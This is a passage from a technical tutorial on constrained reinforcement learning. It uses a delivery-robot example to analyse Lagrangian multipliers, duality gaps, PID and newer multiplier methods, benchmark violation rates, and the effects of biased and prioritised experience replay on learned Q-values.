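| 25.5 | Detour | 0.01 | −4 |
| 21.5 | Shortcut | 0.10 | +5 |
| 26.5 | Detour | 0.01 | −4 |
| 22.5 | Shortcut | 0.10 | +5 |
| 27.5 | Detour | 0.01 | −4 |
| 23.5 | Shortcut | 0.10 | +5 |
| 28.5 | Detour | 0.01 | −4 |
| 24.5 | Detour | 0.01 | −4 |

The last update returns $\lambda$ to 20.5, and the cycle repeats forever. Each cycle contains four shortcuts and five detours, so the crash probability averages exactly 0.05 and the expected reward averages 6.80, the same as under the best feasible policy. But the robot never follows that policy. If the designer stops training and keeps the current policy, the robot will either always take the shortcut and crash twice as often as the operator allows, or always take the detour.

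A smaller step doesn't stop the robot from alternating between the two routes, even though with $\eta = 1$ the multiplier ends up within 0.05 of 24. The multiplier now takes about 480 updates to reach 24, and the robot is over the limit for all of them.

The method adapts to changes that would make a fixed penalty fail. If the customer's payment for the shortcut rises from 10 to 20, the multiplier climbs to about 124 without anyone searching for that value. If the operator tightens the limit to 0.02, the multiplier still hovers around 24, but the robot takes the shortcut in only one out of nine updates.

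### The duality gap

The best score available at a given multiplier is the dual function, $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$. It is never lower than the best return within the limit, because a feasible policy has $J_c(\pi) \le d$ and so loses nothing in the Lagrangian. The lowest value of $g$ is therefore the tightest upper bound on that return, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. For the robot,

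$$g(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 8 - 0.05\,\lambda & \lambda \le 24 \\ 5.84 + 0.04\,\lambda & \lambda \ge 24 \end{cases}$$

At $\lambda = 24$, $g$ reaches its minimum of 6.80, which equals the best feasible reward, so the gap is zero. Each route's slope is the amount by which it is over or under the limit, with the sign reversed, which is why the update rule moves $\lambda$ downhill on $g$.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for constrained MDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every limit. This isn't obvious, since return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities when the agent acts over many steps. The proof shows that the best return is nevertheless a concave function of the limit. The possible visit frequencies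 form a convex set, so given the best policies for two different limits, there is another policy whose visit frequencies, and therefore return and cost, are halfway between theirs. Concavity and the strictly feasible policy together make the gap zero. For the robot, the function is a straight line between limits of 0.01 and 0.10, and the multiplier is its slope, 24. Each extra percentage point of allowed crash probability adds 0.24 points of reward.

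With neural networks the gap is only approximately zero. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Paternain and colleagues point out that most policy networks can't do this, because they output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't put half its probability on passing an obstacle on the left and half on passing it on the right. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a counterexample that the gap can also be nonzero when the constraint has to hold under a range of possible transition probabilities.

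A limit of zero violates the condition that a strictly feasible policy exists, since no policy can have a cost below zero. The basic update can then never lower $\lambda$. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of 0 instead of the Safety Gym benchmark's usual 25, and found that Lagrangian methods became unstable and failed to earn a reasonable reward.

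Even when the gap is exactly zero, the theorem equates two values but doesn't determine which policy a learner will return. At $\lambda = 24$, as under a fixed penalty of that size, the best feasible policy ties with every other mixture of the two routes, and more than half of those mixtures break the limit. Papers often leave this distinction unclear. For example, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) calls training at the best multiplier equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Kushwaha and colleagues add, though only in brackets, that the solution may need a mixture of policies.

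### The monitoring problem

Two years after the duality theorem, the same four researchers published an example in which the best multiplier gives no information about the policy. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent has to monitor two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and otherwise it should be at a third place, $R_0$, as much as possible. From $R_0$ it has to move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either region it can stay or go back to $R_0$.

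The solution is to toss a coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, and no feasible policy can do better, because the two requirements leave at most a third of its time for $R_0$.

Now replace the requirements with fixed weights. The agent earns 1 for each step at $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. (The Lagrangian also subtracts $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/3$ at every step, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.)

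| Weights | What an optimal agent does in the long run | Are both requirements met? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to $R_0$ every second step | No, the other half of the time is less than the two thirds required |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Never visits the region with the lower weight | No |
| One above 1, the other lower | Stays in the region with the higher weight | No |
| Equal, and above 1 | Settles in one region and stays there | Not in any single run |
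| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Depends on which policy the learner returns |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave out the second and fourth rows, but fixed weights don't work in those cases either. In the fourth row, an agent that picked its region by a coin toss would spend half its time in each region on average over many runs. But in every run it would still neglect one region and spend no more than a moment at $R_0$.

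The best multipliers are $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$. Every policy then scores $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, the value of the constrained optimum. The duality gap is zero, but because every policy scores the same, maximizing this score doesn't help the learner find a policy that solves the constrained problem.

Ties like this should be common. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the constrained optimum has to randomise, the best multiplier must make at least two policies equally good. Training the agent with entropy regularisation breaks the tie. If the delivery robot is trained this way, the update rule with $\eta = 100$ settles at the required penalty of about 26.5 without anyone calculating it, and the robot stops switching between routes.

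### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent sees randomly drawn multipliers alongside ordinary states and learns one policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that is best for each multiplier. The update rule is used only at deployment, when the agent repeatedly acts for a fixed number of steps, compares what it has accumulated with the requirement, and adjusts $\lambda$.

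On the monitoring problem, the deployed agent's probability of staying in $R_1$ jumps between 0 and 1. Neither value alone solves the task, but the agent spends a third of its time in $R_1$ on average. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind in each region. In a harder version with continuous movement and four regions, whose required shares of the agent's time ranged from 5% to 20%, the agent met every requirement in all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps.

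The theorem behind this method guarantees that, with probability 1, the long-run time averages satisfy every constraint, and that the expected reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far any single step can be from its requirement. It assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that measurements of each policy's averages are unbiased. It does not guarantee that the constraints hold at any particular moment, or limit how long the averages take to satisfy them.

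That delay leads to crashes for the delivery robot. Suppose the deployed robot updates the multiplier after every delivery, so that a crash adds $0.95\,\eta$ and a safe delivery subtracts $0.05\,\eta$. With $\eta = 1$ and a multiplier that starts at 0, the robot uses the shortcut for roughly 480 deliveries and crashes about 48 times before it first switches to the detour. Starting the multiplier at 24 avoids most of these crashes. With $\eta = 100$, one crash sends the robot to the detour for at least the next 15 deliveries, but the bound on lost reward is then too loose to be useful. Either way, the robot becomes more careful only after harm has happened and someone has recorded it. Adjusting a multiplier during deployment is therefore much better suited to limiting frequent, measurable effects such as wear or energy use than to preventing rare disasters.

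Alternatively, the designer can save the policies from training and draw one at random for each episode. The expected cost is then the average of the saved policies' expected costs. Averaging the networks' parameters does not have this effect. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing the whole sequence of policies impractical.

### Methods in use

Relearning the best policy for every value of $\lambda$ is too slow in large problems, so practical algorithms update the policy and the multiplier in small steps. Reward-constrained policy optimisation, which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, follows the basic update rule but changes the multiplier more slowly than the policy. PPO-Lagrangian adds the same rule to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each policy change small. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, also adjusts a multiplier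 this way.

The convergence proofs depend on the multiplier changing slowly, but this also means the agent may follow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran such a method on the monitoring problem, the multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts and kept growing, but the policy responded only after about 390,000.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the resulting oscillation with control theory. The basic rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier goes on rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and the oversized penalty then pushes the cost far below. The multiplier falls, and the cost climbs again. Their remedy is to add two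 terms, giving proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I_k$ is the running sum of these differences (kept at zero or above), and $\partial_k$ is the latest rise in cost. If the cost goes from 20 to 24 under a limit of 25, the integral term doesn't grow, but the derivative term already adds $4K_D$ to the penalty. The designer must tune three gains instead of one step size.

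Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead searches at each update for a nearby policy that earns more reward while keeping its predicted cost within the limit. It keeps the step short enough for the prediction to be reliable. This guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, but it requires a projection and a time-consuming line search. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also ranks Lagrangian methods first for safety, though CPO-type methods keep more of the reward.

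Recent work tries to make the penalty react sooner. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to give each state its own multiplier. This makes the oscillation worse, so the method adds a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the disturbances that push the cost off target, compensates for them, and tightens the limit gradually instead of imposing it from the start. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) computes the multiplier directly from the latest batch of episodes, and its penalty can switch on before the average cost reaches the limit.

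### How often trained agents go over the limit

These two 2026 papers also measured how much of training agents spent over the limit with different multipliers. All the agents in the table were trained with PPO on simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues used CarPush and RacecarGoal, and Yu, Song and colleagues used Ant and Walker2d, with five random seeds in each case.

| Task | Basic multiplier | PID | The paper's own method |
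|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Ant | 39% | not reported | 7% |
| Walker2d | 42% | not reported | 13% |

The developers of the new method ran the comparison in both papers, and the results on the first two tasks vary by 11 to 25 percentage points between seeds. The advantage also depends on the underlying algorithm. With DDPG, which learns from stored experience, the three figures on RacecarGoal were close, at 71%, 72% and 68%. Both papers find that the basic multiplier violates the constraint for a large part of training. On Ant and Walker2d it still finished with average costs of 22 and 13, within the limit of 25, so the final cost alone doesn't show how much of training was unsafe.

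The final policies can also exceed the limit. HASARD is a benchmark of six tasks, each at three difficulty levels, in which the agent sees through a camera. Yu, Song and colleagues report average costs at the end of training for all 18 settings. PPO met the budget in 3 settings with the basic multiplier and in 9 with PID control, while their own method met it in all 18. PID control was never more than 5% over budget. The basic multiplier was at most 15% over in every setting but one, where the cost was nearly twice the budget. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty strength, met the budget in 10 settings, but on one task at the highest level its cost was 429 against a budget of 50.

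A multiplier can also leave the allowed cost unused. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a Lagrangian version of PPO ended with a cost below 1 in six of the eight multi-robot velocity tasks and a cost of 60 in another.

All of these figures are averages over episodes, which is what the method controls, but individual episodes can be much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested final policies on a swimming robot. PPO with PID control had an average cost of 22.4, under the benchmark's usual limit of 25, but a violation rate of 28%. With TRPO as the base algorithm, the average was 21.3 and the violation rate 38%. Sootla and colleagues recorded costs during training on a driving task. PID control had an average cost of 13.7, but one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. The basic multiplier had a higher average, 16.7, but one episode in a hundred had a cost of 64 or more. They saw no significant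 difference between the two methods even after considerable tuning, which weakens the claims for PID control.

Spoor and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison. They trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each, to map the best return available at each level of cost. They then ran the basic update rule, PID control and the best fixed weight at two cost limits per task, which brought the total to 2,480 training runs. The best weight differed greatly between tasks. Which update rule did better depended on the cost limit, even within a single task, so a benchmark that tests one limit per task can favour either rule by accident.

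Lagrangian methods can also fail even when agents have an easy way to stay safe. Lin and colleagues let agents in a small grid world switch on a shield that blocks every move into a hazard. Two Lagrangian methods still ended with a high probability of entering a hazard. Lin and colleagues' own method, which optimises safety separately from the task, reduced that probability to zero.

### Choosing a policy from the training run

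The last policy is a poor default, as the robot's cycle shows. A designer should save policies regularly, discard those from when the multiplier was first rising, and measure the reward and cost of the rest on new episodes. If the operator needs a single deterministic policy, the designer keeps the one with the highest reward among those whose cost is within the limit, which for the robot is the detour.

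The chosen policy then needs another test on new episodes, because picking the best of many policies favours those that got lucky. A robot that always takes the shortcut has about a 6% chance of passing a test that allows at most five crashes in 100 deliveries. If the designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%.

The test has to use the policy exactly as it will run, because many teams train a randomised policy and then deploy its average or most probable action. Suppose the operator's limit were 0.06. The best mixture would take the shortcut with probability 5/9, but a robot that always chose the more probable route would take the shortcut every time and crash at a rate of 0.10.

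Averaging makes sense when the saved policies fall on both sides of the limit and the requirement concerns expected cost. With one constraint, two policies are enough. If their costs are $c_{\text{low}} < d < c_{\text{high}}$, drawing the costlier one for a fraction

$$\frac{d - c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}$$

of episodes brings the expected cost to exactly $d$. For the robot the fraction is 4/9. A somewhat smaller fraction leaves room for errors in the measured costs. Averaging is the wrong tool if the requirement covers every run, since the costlier policy will then break it whenever the draw selects it.

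The training log should contain the multiplier, the reward and the unsmoothed cost at every update, along with the share of updates over the limit and the 90th and 99th percentiles of episode cost. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) gives an example of a healthy multiplier on a ride-hailing system. The multiplier starts near zero, rises while the policy violates the service requirement, and then stays in a narrow band. However, a multiplier can be steady even when the policy often exceeds the limit. On Ant, the basic multiplier moved by less than 0.01 per update on average while the cost was over the limit 39% of the time, and the method with far fewer violations moved its multiplier more than ten times as much.

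If the multiplier never stops rising, the limit may be infeasible. If the operator demanded a crash probability of 0.005 and the robot had only its two routes, even the detour would exceed the limit, so $\lambda$ would rise at every update. If the multiplier stays at its maximum, the cap may be too low. Yu, Song and colleagues cap theirs at 10. With the delivery robot's rewards, that cap would keep the robot on the shortcut permanently, because it switches to the detour only when $\lambda$ reaches 24.

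The multiplier's starting value and step size still need tuning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that large values can reduce reward and small ones can lead to violations. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, from a similar library, starts the multiplier at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035 for a cost limit of 25. It also divides the combined learning signal by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause abrupt policy changes. Because the multiplier starts so low, the agent faces almost no penalty early in training. These settings therefore suit a simulator but not a robot already working among people.

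## What an agent learns from a biased replay buffer

Biased replay changes how often an agent learns from each stored experience but, unlike a penalty, does not change the rewards. Its effect on the learned policy depends on which experiences it replays more often.

Suppose the delivery robot replays its detour runs ten times as often as its shortcut runs, but draws at random among the runs on each route. One stored detour run in a hundred is a crash, so the detour's entry in the Q-table still settles at 5.84. This is *pair bias*, in which some state-action pairs get extra updates but the outcomes of each pair keep their natural proportions. If the robot instead picks out its crashes for extra replay, it introduces *outcome bias*, which changes those proportions and therefore the average that the table records.

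### Extra updates for some state-action pairs

Let $D(s,a)$ be the fraction of all updates that go to one state-action pair. An update then changes that pair's entry by an average of

$$\alpha\,D(s,a)\,\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the mean reward. Pair bias changes $D$ and nothing inside the bracket. The table stops drifting only when every bracket is zero, which is the equation that defines $Q^*$, so the limit is the same for any $D$ as long as no pair is left out.

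$D$ does affect how fast the agent learns. For Q-learning without replay, *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) gives a sample bound that grows in proportion to $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the frequency of the least-visited pair. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same dependence for the best current guarantee when the required accuracy is high. If the detour's share of the updates falls from a half to a hundredth, that part of the bound grows fifty-fold.

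Ordinary replay draws uniformly from the buffer. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, proved that table-based Q-learning still converges to $Q^*$ in this case. The buffer is a finite sample, so at any moment it has some outcome bias by chance. After 100 shortcut runs it will typically hold between 7 and 13 crashes, which give table entries between 8.6 and 7.4. New experience corrects the error, provided the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair at a steady rate. The proof requires more updates in total when the agent makes more replay updates per real step.

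Pair bias can cause errors in Q-learning that maximises average reward per step, an objective used for some systems that run continuously and have no natural discount. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, showed that this kind of Q-learning converges to the wrong values if all pairs share one step size and don't get equal numbers of updates. Applied to the delivery robot, their equations imply that the route with the larger product of mean reward and update share ends up with the higher entry. If the detour gets 60% of the updates, its product is $0.6 \times 5.84 = 3.50$, against $0.4 \times 8 = 3.20$ for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour. But biasing the updates is not a reliable way to make the robot safe, because subtracting 10 from both rewards sends it back to the shortcut without changing which route is better. Chen and Nanda's remedy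 is to give each pair its own step size, which shrinks with the number of visits to that pair.

Pair bias also matters when the agent doesn't store a separate value for each pair. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with two decisions. The right action in the first state is worth about 100, and the wrong action in the second state is worth −35. The learner has too few parameters to store both numbers, and always values the second action at 1.25 times the first. Its estimates are a compromise that depends on how the data divide between these two pairs. With roughly equal amounts, it chooses correctly in both states. If more than about 65% of the samples from the two pairs come from the first, it chooses wrongly in both. Each action's outcomes occur in the same proportions throughout.

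A neural network has far more parameters, but it also shares them between states. Santos and colleagues tested networks large enough to represent the right values, and found that performance still fell as the data moved away from what an optimal policy would collect, even when the dataset contained every state-action pair. Replaying dangerous situations more often may therefore change a network's policy even if the outcomes keep their natural proportions, and the change might not make it safer.

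### The fixed point under outcome bias

Let the replay share $\rho$ be the fraction of updates to a pair that come from biased replay. The share can differ from pair to pair. Let $R_b$ and $p_b$ be the mean reward and next-state frequencies among the replayed transitions, and write $\tilde V(s') = \max_b \tilde Q(s',b)$. The table then settles where

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = (1-\rho)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big] + \rho\,\Big[R_b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_b(s'|s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

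This is the ordinary equation for optimal values in an environment with transition probabilities $(1-\rho)p + \rho p_b$ and rewards mixed in the same way. With pair bias alone, $R_b = R$ and $p_b = p$, so $\rho$ cancels and $\tilde Q = Q^*$.

Szlak and Shamir proved that, for given mixing proportions, the equation has exactly one solution. If two Q-tables differ by at most $x$ in every entry, applying the right-hand side to both brings them within $\gamma x$ of each other. Repeating this moves every starting table towards that solution.

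Replaying even a small share of accidents can have a large effect in tasks with many steps, because each value estimate builds on later estimates that replay has already lowered. Suppose an agent walks ten steps along a cliff and slips with probability 0.01 at each step. Its true chance of falling is 9.6%. If a tenth of the updates at every step are replayed slips, the apparent chance of slipping rises to 0.109 per step, and the apparent chance of falling rises to 68%. The agent's caution compounds over the steps, as it does under a risk measure applied at each step.

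### The share also depends on where the agent goes

A designer doesn't set $\rho$ directly. In Szlak and Shamir's algorithm, each update is a replay with probability $v$ and a real step otherwise. If a replay picks the pair with probability $w(s,a)$ and a real step visits it with probability $\mu(s,a)$, then

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{v\,w(s,a)}{v\,w(s,a) + (1-v)\,\mu(s,a)}$$

The formula in their proof leaves out $\mu$, which amounts to assuming that every real step visits every pair. Suppose half of all updates are replays of shortcut crashes and the robot takes the shortcut on a tenth of its real deliveries. Their formula gives 0.50 as the share of the shortcut's updates that are replayed crashes, but the true share is 0.91.

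This omission also weakens their convergence theorem, which requires the replay weights to settle but not the visit frequencies. The same replay settings can lead to different policies. Suppose 5% of updates replay shortcut crashes, and the robot takes its preferred route on 95% of real deliveries and the other on 5%. If it starts out preferring the shortcut, replays make up about 0.05 of the shortcut's updates, the shortcut's entry is 7.06, and the robot stays on the shortcut. If it starts out preferring the detour, replays make up 0.51 of the shortcut's updates, the shortcut's entry is −1.23, and the robot stays on the detour. Which of these happens depends on its early experience. If the robot gradually stops exploring, the replay share on the route it abandons approaches 1.

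With exploration that doesn't change over time, the visit frequencies do settle, and the fixed point is the one above with the corrected share.

### The delivery robot under biased replay

Take the shares as given, and suppose every biased replay is a crash, which returns −10. If only the shortcut's crashes get extra replay, the two entries are

$$\text{shortcut: } 8(1-\rho) - 10\rho = 8 - 18\rho \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 5.84$$

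They are equal at $\rho = 2.16/18 = 0.12$. With any larger share, the robot always takes the detour and meets the operator's limit of 0.05. At $\rho = 0.12$, the shortcut's apparent crash probability is about 0.21, roughly twice the true probability.

To treat only the shortcut this way, however, the designer has to know already which route is the dangerous one. An even-handed designer might replay the crashes on both routes at the same share. The detour's entry is then $5.84 - 15.84\rho$, and the difference between the routes is

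$$(8 - 18\rho) - (5.84 - 15.84\rho) = 2.16\,(1-\rho)$$

This is positive for every share below 1, so the robot never leaves the shortcut.

| Replay share ρ | Shortcut | Detour, no extra crashes | Detour, same share as the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| 0.05 | 7.10 | 5.84 | 5.05 |
| 0.12 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 3.94 |
| 0.30 | 2.60 | 5.84 | 1.09 |
| 0.90 | −8.20 | 5.84 | −8.42 |

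Equal shares fail because they don't depend on how often each route really crashes. At a share of 0.30, the apparent crash probability is 0.37 on the shortcut and 0.31 on the detour, so a tenfold difference in risk has almost disappeared. Mixing the same bad outcome into both routes in the same proportion shrinks the difference between them without reversing it.

A better rule gives each stored crash a fixed multiple $k$ of the weight of a successful run and draws all updates from the buffer. The detour has few crashes to replay, so its entry falls much less than the shortcut's. The robot switches to the detour once $k$ exceeds about 2.5. The designer no longer needs to know which route is dangerous, but the required multiple depends on the rewards, and rises to 141 if the shortcut's reward is 100.

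Reproducing the earlier CVaR calculation, which multiplied both crash probabilities by 5, also takes a different share for each route. Raising a crash probability $p$ to $kp$ requires a share of $p(k-1)/(1-p)$, which for $k=5$ is 0.44 on the shortcut and 0.04 on the detour. The designer would need estimates of both crash probabilities to set these shares, and with good enough estimates could check each route against the limit instead.

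### The equivalent change of reward

Although Szlak and Shamir leave the optimisation criterion unchanged, a short derivation, which isn't in their paper, shows that every fixed point of biased replay is also the result of ordinary learning with a different reward. Take the biased table $\tilde Q$ and define

$$r'(s,a) = \tilde Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_b \tilde Q(s',b)$$

using the true transition probabilities $p$. Moving the sum to the other side gives

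$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r'(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_b \tilde Q(s',b)$$

This is the equation for optimal values in the true environment when the reward is $r'$. It has only one solution, so $\tilde Q$ is the optimal Q-function for $r'$. An agent that replays crashes therefore learns the same Q-values, and makes the same choices, as an agent that receives reward $r'$ and replays nothing.

Substituting the fixed point shows what the new reward is:

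$$r' = R + \rho\,\Big[\Big(R_b + \gamma\sum_{s'}p_b\,\tilde V(s')\Big) - \Big(R + \gamma\sum_{s'}p\,\tilde V(s')\Big)\Big]$$

The large bracket is the value of a replayed outcome minus the value of an average one. Replaying bad outcomes therefore has the same effect as penalizing each action by the replay share times how much worse the replayed outcomes are than average. At $\rho = 0.12$, the penalty on the shortcut is 2.16, the same as a penalty of 21.60 for each crash there and none for crashes on the detour.

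The limitations of fixed rewards therefore also apply to biased replay. The best policy within the operator's limit takes the shortcut with probability 4/9, and no set of replay weights makes it the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate's theorem also applies, so biased replay cannot in general rank policies by whether they meet a threshold. A designer could keep adjusting the replay share in response to the measured crash rate, but the share would then act as a multiplier, and the robot would switch routes whenever the share crossed 0.12.

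Replay is weaker than a change of reward because it can only reweight outcomes that the environment produces. Suppose again that the customer pays 100 on delivery and the robot then crashes on the way home, so a crashed shortcut run returns 90. Even if every update for the shortcut came from a crash, the shortcut's learned value would be 90, far above anything the detour can earn. No amount of replay would therefore move the robot to the detour, whereas a crash penalty above about 1,035 would.

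### Missing harms and missing limits

A buffer can't replay a harm that it doesn't contain. The robot has a 37% chance of completing its first 100 detours without a crash, and until it crashes, no replay rule can lower the detour's value to account for crashes. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs will probably be missing from the buffer for thousands of runs. The designer could add invented crashes to the buffer, but this requires the expert knowledge that the method is supposed to avoid. False crash reports cause the opposite problem. A rule that favours the worst outcomes keeps replaying them, so they persist, as they do in Heger's Q̂-learning.

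The operator's limit of 0.05 doesn't appear in this scheme either. The designer sets the replay probability $v$ and a rule for the weights. In Szlak and Shamir's version, the rule favours actions with variable rewards and, for each of those actions, the outcomes with the lowest rewards. These settings don't determine a crash rate. As with a fixed penalty, the designer has to find workable settings by trial and repeat the search whenever the rewards change. If the shortcut's reward is 20 instead of 10, the share needed on the shortcut alone rises from 0.12 to 0.41.

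### Prioritised replay

Outcome bias can also enter without any thought of safety. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, wanted agents to learn faster when useful experiences are rare. In one of their test problems, the agent earns a reward only after choosing correctly $n$ times in a row, so random behaviour succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$ and the buffer fills up with failures. Their method favours surprising transitions. It measures surprise by the temporal-difference error $\delta_i$, the difference between the new estimate from transition $i$ and the current entry, and draws the transition with probability

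$$P(i) = \frac{|\delta_i|^{\omega}}{\sum_j |\delta_j|^{\omega}}$$

The exponent $\omega$, usually written $\alpha$, sets how strongly the method favours transitions with large errors. At $\omega = 0$, all transitions are equally likely to be sampled. A small constant added to each $|\delta_i|$ ensures that every transition can be sampled. The method did better than uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

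The delivery robot's errors never go away, because the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes crashes. At the shortcut entry's correct value of 8, a success has an error of 2 and a crash an error of 18. With $\omega = 1$, each crash is therefore nine times as likely to be replayed as each success. Since successes are nine times as common, half of the replayed shortcut runs are crashes, and the entry starts to fall. Without any correction, it settles at 5, where a quarter of the replayed runs are crashes. The detour's entry settles at 4.54. The robot still takes the shortcut, but the difference between the two entries has shrunk from 2.16 to 0.46.

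However, prioritised replay favours surprising outcomes, whether good or bad, so it isn't a form of caution. A gamble that gives a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise has a true mean of 1. Under the same settings, its estimated value settles at 9.13, so an agent would prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 5.

### A sampling rule as a change of loss

Networks learn by reducing a loss, a measure of how far their estimates are from the targets. Each sampled transition contributes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, showed that any non-uniform sampling rule has the same average effect as uniform sampling with a different loss. If a buffer of $N$ transitions gives transition $i$ the priority $m_i$ and the gradient $g_i$,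 then

$$\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\bar m}\,g_i$$

where $\bar m$ is the average priority. The left side is the expected gradient under prioritised sampling. The right side samples uniformly and multiplies each gradient by its relative priority. A designer who replays every crash five times as often could therefore keep uniform sampling and multiply the loss on crashes by five. The average correction points in the same direction, and only the noise around it differs.

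For prioritised replay, the equivalent loss has a simple form. Suppose the original loss is proportional to $|\delta|^\tau$, where $\tau = 2$ is the squared error and $\tau = 1$ the absolute error. Its gradient has size $|\delta|^{\tau-1}$, and sampling multiplies this by $|\delta|^\omega$. Schaul and colleagues also apply a correction with an exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies it by $|\delta|^{-\omega\beta}$. The method therefore minimises

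$$|\delta|^{\,\tau+\omega-\omega\beta}$$

up to a constant factor. The power determines which summary of the outcomes the agent learns. A power of 2 gives the mean, which is what Q-values are supposed to be, and a power of 1 gives the median. Higher powers give more weight to outliers. The entries for the robot are as follows:

| Loss and sampling | Power of δ | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
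| Squared error, uniform | 2 | 8.00 | 5.84 |
| Squared error, ω = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 5.00 | 4.54 |
| Squared error, ω = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 6.68 | 5.47 |
| Squared error, any ω, β = 1 | 2 | 8.00 | 5.84 |
| Absolute error, uniform | 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 |
| Absolute error, ω = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 8.00 | 5.84 |

With an absolute error and uniform sampling, crashes have no effect on the Q-table's values, because the median run on either route is a success. This matters in practice because deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-table with a neural network, traditionally use the Huber loss. It is a squared error for small errors and an absolute error above a threshold, usually 1. With uniform sampling and that threshold, the shortcut's entry would be 9.89. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 would leave it at 9.89, since every error above the threshold changes the entry by the same amount. Unless the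 designer of such an agent rescales the rewards or changes the loss, adding a crash penalty may have almost no effect.

Fujimoto and colleagues used the equivalence to fix prioritised replay. Their sampling method combines the Huber loss with priorities that never fall below 1, so the error in the equivalent loss is never raised to a power above 2. They also derived the loss that gives the same average gradient under uniform sampling. On a simulated humanoid, the base algorithm scored 6,438, and adding standard prioritised replay lowered this to 5,629. The fixed sampling method scored 7,856 and the uniform version 8,266. That difference is within the margin of error, so the gain on this task came from the loss, not the sampling. Sampling mattered more on ten Atari games, where the fixed method beat standard prioritised replay in nine, but the uniform version did worse than standard prioritised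 replay in six. These scores measure reward, so they don't show whether either method makes an agent safer.

### Importance weights

The correction that Schaul and colleagues use multiplies each update by an importance weight,

$$w_i = \Big(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\Big)^{\beta}$$

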